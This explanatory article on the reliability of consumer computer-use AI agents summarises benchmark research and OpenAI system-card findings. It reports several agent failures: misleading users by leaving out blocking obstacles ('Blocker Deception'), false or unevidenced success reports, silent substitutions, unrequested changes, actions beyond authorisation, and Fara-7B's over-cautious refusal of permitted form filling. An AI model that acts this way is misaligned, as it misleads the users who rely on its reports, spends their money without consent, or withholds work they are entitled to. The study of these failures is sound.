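Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop programs and web browsers. Agent S3, an agent program running OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others with the same model and instructions, so a demonstration chosen from the successful runs could show a task that the agent failed at other times.

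In a separate comparison with three runs per task, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of runs on average, and it succeeded in all three runs on 45.4% of tasks (pass^3). If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^3 would have been about 19%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and it did many others dependably. An errand that has worked several times is probably one of the dependable ones, but the user can't tell in advance whether a new errand will be.

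A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two runs can diverge from the first step. To test whether this caused the inconsistency, the researchers removed the randomness from three small models and ran the tasks again. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Pass^3 was still lower than average success for all three models, so random word choice can't be the only cause. Making each model follow one fixed plan did not consistently improve results either.

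The researchers also tested cosmetic changes to the computer's screen that didn't affect the task. With these changes, pass^3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 dropped from 45.4% to 41.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed. A consumer agent faces similar changes whenever a shop moves a banner or tries a new layout.

### Unclear instructions and changing plans

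Unclear instructions had a larger effect. In one test, the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grading program would check. In others, they kept the original wording but let the agents retry a failed task up to five times, either without feedback or after a simulated user explained what was wrong. The table gives pass^3 for each version.

| Version | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
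|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

An agent can interpret a vague task reasonably and still be graded as failing, so some of the measured unreliability comes from the tests. But real users also give vague instructions, as the Washington Post columnist did when he asked Operator to "find" eggs.

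Consumers would probably see smaller improvements. Someone who writes clearer instructions from a grading program already knows what counts as success, and the simulated user was told where the agent had gone wrong, whereas a real customer has to notice the mistake first. Retrying is also safer in a test than after a wrong purchase, when the money has already been spent.

Agents can also take different routes through the same task, and some routes are more likely to fail than others. To test this, the researchers had a model review earlier runs, labeled by whether they succeeded, and write a plan for later ones. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell in the first round and only partly recovered in the second, ending at 66.2%, down from 67.3%. The researchers suspect this was because Claude tended to solve tasks by writing code,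 which made changes that the reviewing model had difficulty detecting.

An agent's maker could similarly save the steps that work on a popular booking site and reuse them, but it would need to check which bookings had actually succeeded.

### Reliability as models improve

Agents can become more capable without becoming much more dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dated from early 2024 and the newest, including GPT-5.5, from 2026. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, the researchers divided reliability into four dimensions:

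- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is whether the agent still works when someone rewords the request, a data format changes or a tool fails.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task with five successes scores 1, one with four scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. A task with five failures also scores 1, because the result is the same every time, so the score needs to be read alongside the success rate.

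Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose substantially. The improvement in reliability was moderate on a customer-service test and barely visible on GAIA, a set of 165 research and web tasks. Even the newest models still produced inconsistent results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

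Recent models were better at judging their overall chances of success, but this didn't always help to identify the failures. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 bookings and says it is 80% confident about every one. Its confidence is accurate on average, but the user can't use it to work out which 20 bookings failed. On the GAIA benchmark, recent models were not noticeably better than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse.

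Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but several did worse when they reworded a request. For example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". The leading models Li tested also handled lost replies well, but not slow requests.

The overall reliability score gives consistency, robustness and predictability equal weight, which the researchers acknowledge is a subjective choice. Many models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so the overall score had less room to rise. The team also ran each benchmark with only one agent program, and a different one might have produced different results.

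Separate reliability tests could still be useful as models improve, although high average scores weaken the case for them. If an agent averages 99% on a set of tasks and its runs are independent, its pass^10 must be at least 90%. But that average could still hide a few tasks that fail often, and it doesn't measure how much damage a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would otherwise look excellent.

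### Refund tests from the merchant's side

The customer-service test was τ-bench (tau-bench), which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with pass^k. Its retail and airline tasks include returns, refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings. A simulated customer contacts the company, and the agent looks up the order and decides what to do under the company's rules. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now more than two years old, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

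Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the test's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the grading key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the remaining 26, and the models' accuracy rose significantly. The models' confidence also looked more justified, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong.

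The researchers used a language model to check the agents' work on these 26 tasks for four kinds of violation: changing something without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check, and letting a customer talk the agent out of following company policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But a refund that is $10 short is easy to miss, so many customers could still lose money even if the violation rate is low.

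The agent in τ-bench works for the merchant. It succeeds if it refuses a refund that the policy doesn't allow, even when the customer pleads for one. A consumer agent, working for the customer, can't see the company's database, has to find the order through the website or by writing to customer service, and may need to ask for an exception. A good τ-bench score shows that a model can apply a refund policy, which would help on either side of the conversation, but not that it can get a customer's money back from a reluctant company.

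### Errors on live websites

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of small Microsoft models that operate web browsers, and classifies the errors that these models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made on live websites. The error table covers WebTailBench, a collection of less common web tasks. Its percentages appear to be shares of the runs in which an AI judge found an error, so they show what went wrong in faulty runs but not how often runs were faulty. One run can contain several errors.

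| Error | Largest Fara-1.5 model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early or skipped part of the task | 74.0% | 91.5% |
| Reported something the evidence contradicted | 43.1% | 19.2% |
| Used a wrong value or broke a condition | 34.7% | 25.9% |
| Clicked in the wrong place | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| Reported a fact without any evidence | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| Claimed an action that couldn't have happened, or made up the user's details | 2.3% | 0.2% |
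| Silently substituted a similar item | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Made a lasting change nobody had requested | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Claimed a possible action that it hadn't carried out | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Went past a point that needed the user's permission | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Unfinished tasks are the most common problem and often the easiest to spot. False reports are also common. Muse's message that the Marriott payment had failed would be a false report if the hotel's page showed that the payment had succeeded. Silent substitution is rare, but the user may not discover it until the goods arrive. If someone orders gluten-free bread and the agent replaces it with an ordinary loaf, the order page will look complete.

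The low rates for unwanted changes and missing permission may understate the risk in consumer use. The tests let agents stop before a purchase, so they had fewer chances to buy the wrong thing than a consumer agent has.

In one example, a Fara-1.5 model had to list five chemistry research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, that were still open to early applicants. It searched LinkedIn sensibly and returned five jobs, but one was in Verona, a different city. The judge gave the model 94% for its process but failed the result. Over the whole benchmark, the largest Fara-1.5 model passed on process in 72.9% of runs but reached the right result in only 40.2%. An agent based on GPT-5.4 scored 79.6% on process and 57.4% on results.

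Longer runs succeeded less often. Compounding errors are one likely reason, but runs also get long because the task is hard or because the agent is stuck and keeps going until it reaches the 100-step limit. Very short runs often failed too, because the agent answered before it had done enough work.

Too much caution can also make an agent unreliable. An earlier Microsoft model, Fara-7B, scored 0% on a set of online forms even though the user had supplied every detail and given permission to submit. It refused nearly all of them as a privacy risk. A model trained on examples of form filling completed about 80% of them.

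### Wrong items and outdated choices

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a request changes during a task. The agents received video from a person's point of view, as smart glasses might provide, while they shopped or saved videos and places on simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. For comparison, they also did the same 200 tasks from complete typed instructions. Six models averaged 86.1% with typed instructions and 63.4% when the video and requests arrived during the task.

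The researchers examined 807 failures by four of the models and could label 604 of them. Another AI model assigned most of the labels, and a person handled some unclear cases. The table compares the typed tasks with those that changed along the way.

| Error | Typed instructions | Changing video and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an item that didn't match the request | 74 | 112 |
| Acted on an unresolved or outdated request | 0 | 91 |
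| Misread something visible in the video | 0 | 33 |
| Didn't carry out the change, or spoiled a correct result | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 82 | 260 |

With typed instructions, nine in ten labelled failures came from choosing the wrong item. Most consumer agents currently work from typed or spoken requests, so these figures are more relevant to them than the failures with video. But the weaker models produced most of the failures. GPT-6.1 Terra, the strongest model tested, accounted for only four of the 82 in the first column.

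An agent could also leave someone with two bookings when the user changes the request. In tests of such changes, some agents found a suitable new item but left the old one selected. A traveller who switches from Friday to Saturday could pay for both nights if the agent books Saturday without cancelling Friday.

In a comparison of 98 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 73.5% of the time when the request changed while it was working, but only 53.1% when the request changed after it had stopped and it had to resume. In most of the tasks that accounted for the difference, it found a valid new answer but also kept the old selection. Before reporting success, an agent should therefore check that the basket or booking list contains the new item and nothing left over from the old request.

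The main tests ran each task once in each setting. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues ran 46 pairs of tasks three times to see whether additional requests made the work harder. Some differences reversed from one run to the next, so a single round could have led them to the opposite conclusion.

### Obstacles the agent leaves out

An agent can also mislead its user by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models that performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception".

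If a user asks a consumer agent to cancel three subscriptions and the third site demands a code that the agent can't obtain, the agent might report only the two successful cancellations. Everything in its message could be true, but the user would still pay for another month of the third subscription.

Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging because instructions are much quicker to change than a model. But the result doesn't show how often the problem occurs in OpenAI's consumer products, where agents may encounter blocked logins more often than missing files.

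Progress on one kind of failure doesn't guarantee progress on another. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on the kind of failure that leads to unapproved purchases. But failures could still occur at a low rate in practice, since even 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

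### The latest scores

Agents' scores on computer-use tests have risen quickly. Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought the eggs in early 2025, scored 58.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. By spring 2026, an agent that Awadallah and colleagues built with GPT-5.4 had scored 83.4%. Their largest Fara-1.5 model, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 72.3%.

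| Benchmark | Model or agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% |
| EgoUseBench, typed instructions | GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.0% |
| EgoUseBench, typed instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% |
| WebVoyager | Agent based on GPT-5.4 | 93.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Agent based on GPT-5.4 | 83.4% |

The OSWorld 2.0 results come from OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks are long, Astra's 72.6% isn't comparable to GPT-5's 57.6% on the original OSWorld. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and says they are better at using computers.

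None of the scores in the table is a pass^k score. If Terra's 94% is accurate and runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in all ten runs of the same task is somewhere between 54% and 94%. With only 200 tasks, the 94% could be off by about three percentage points. A shopper deciding whether to let an agent reorder groceries every week would learn more from ten runs each of 50 typical orders than from one run each of 500 different orders.

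### What test sites leave out

These tests mostly leave out real logins and payments. When Awadallah and colleagues collected training runs on live websites, they ended any run in which the agent asked about a real login, a checkout or a final booking step. In their evaluations, an agent that asked the user a question received a standard reply telling it to continue without inventing details or taking an irreversible step. On WebTailBench, stopping at such a point counted as success if the agent lacked the information to continue. An agent can therefore pass a hotel task without pressing "Pay", the step where the Marriott booking went wrong. EgoUseBench's shopping tasks also end before payment, with items in a basket.

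Websites also block agents less often in these tests than in consumer use. Awadallah and colleagues used a browser service that reduces blocking, and ran blocked tasks a second time without it. This is a sensible way to compare models, since a model shouldn't lose points because a site rejected its network address. But if a user's bank or airline blocks the agent, the task has failed for that user.

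Interruptions can lower scores considerably. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine everyday disturbances, including pop-ups, lost connections and login checks, to OSWorld's 369 tasks. The success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model, fell from 24.2% to 10.3% with pop-ups and 10.5% with login checks. It often kept trying when a login screen or dead connection made it impossible to continue. All the models in these tests were weak by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current products, but the same disturbances would still be a useful test for them.

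Live pages change while an agent is working. Test designers usually have to limit this to keep comparisons fair, for example by updating old travel dates or freezing a shop's catalogue. On a real booking site, the price can rise by, say, $40 between the search and the payment, and an agent that handles a frozen page perfectly may have had no practice at noticing the increase.

Graders can check an agent's work more thoroughly on artificial websites than on live ones. Awadallah and colleagues built six, including email, calendar and marketplace sites, and could compare each site's database before and after a run to check that the agent made the intended change and nothing else. A second booking would show up even if the final page mentioned only one. On a live site, the grader usually has to rely on screenshots and the agent's report. Artificial sites can also be useful for training. Training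 on copies of four real websites raised a model's success on the live versions from 73.4% to 83.4%, which suggests that a good copy captures much of what matters.

Tests on a copy of a service don't put a customer's money at risk. Testers reset the database after each run, so a mistaken purchase doesn't reduce the budget for the next task or lead to a week of emails about a refund. In a success rate, buying the wrong $20 cable counts the same as buying the wrong $900 flight. Weighting each failure by the money and time needed to fix it would give consumers a more useful number.

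The tests almost entirely leave out other people's limits. Simulated users answer immediately at any hour, and simulated sellers never have to wait outside an apartment building. The main success scores also don't measure the burden on the website. Awadallah and colleagues removed inefficient runs from their training data, but an agent that reloaded Resy thousands of times to get one table could still pass a test that checked only for the booking.

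Test results also go out of date. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, with changes to the wording, data formats and tools, because real services change even if the model doesn't. An agent that completed ten out of ten orders in June may be less reliable in December if the shop has redesigned its checkout.
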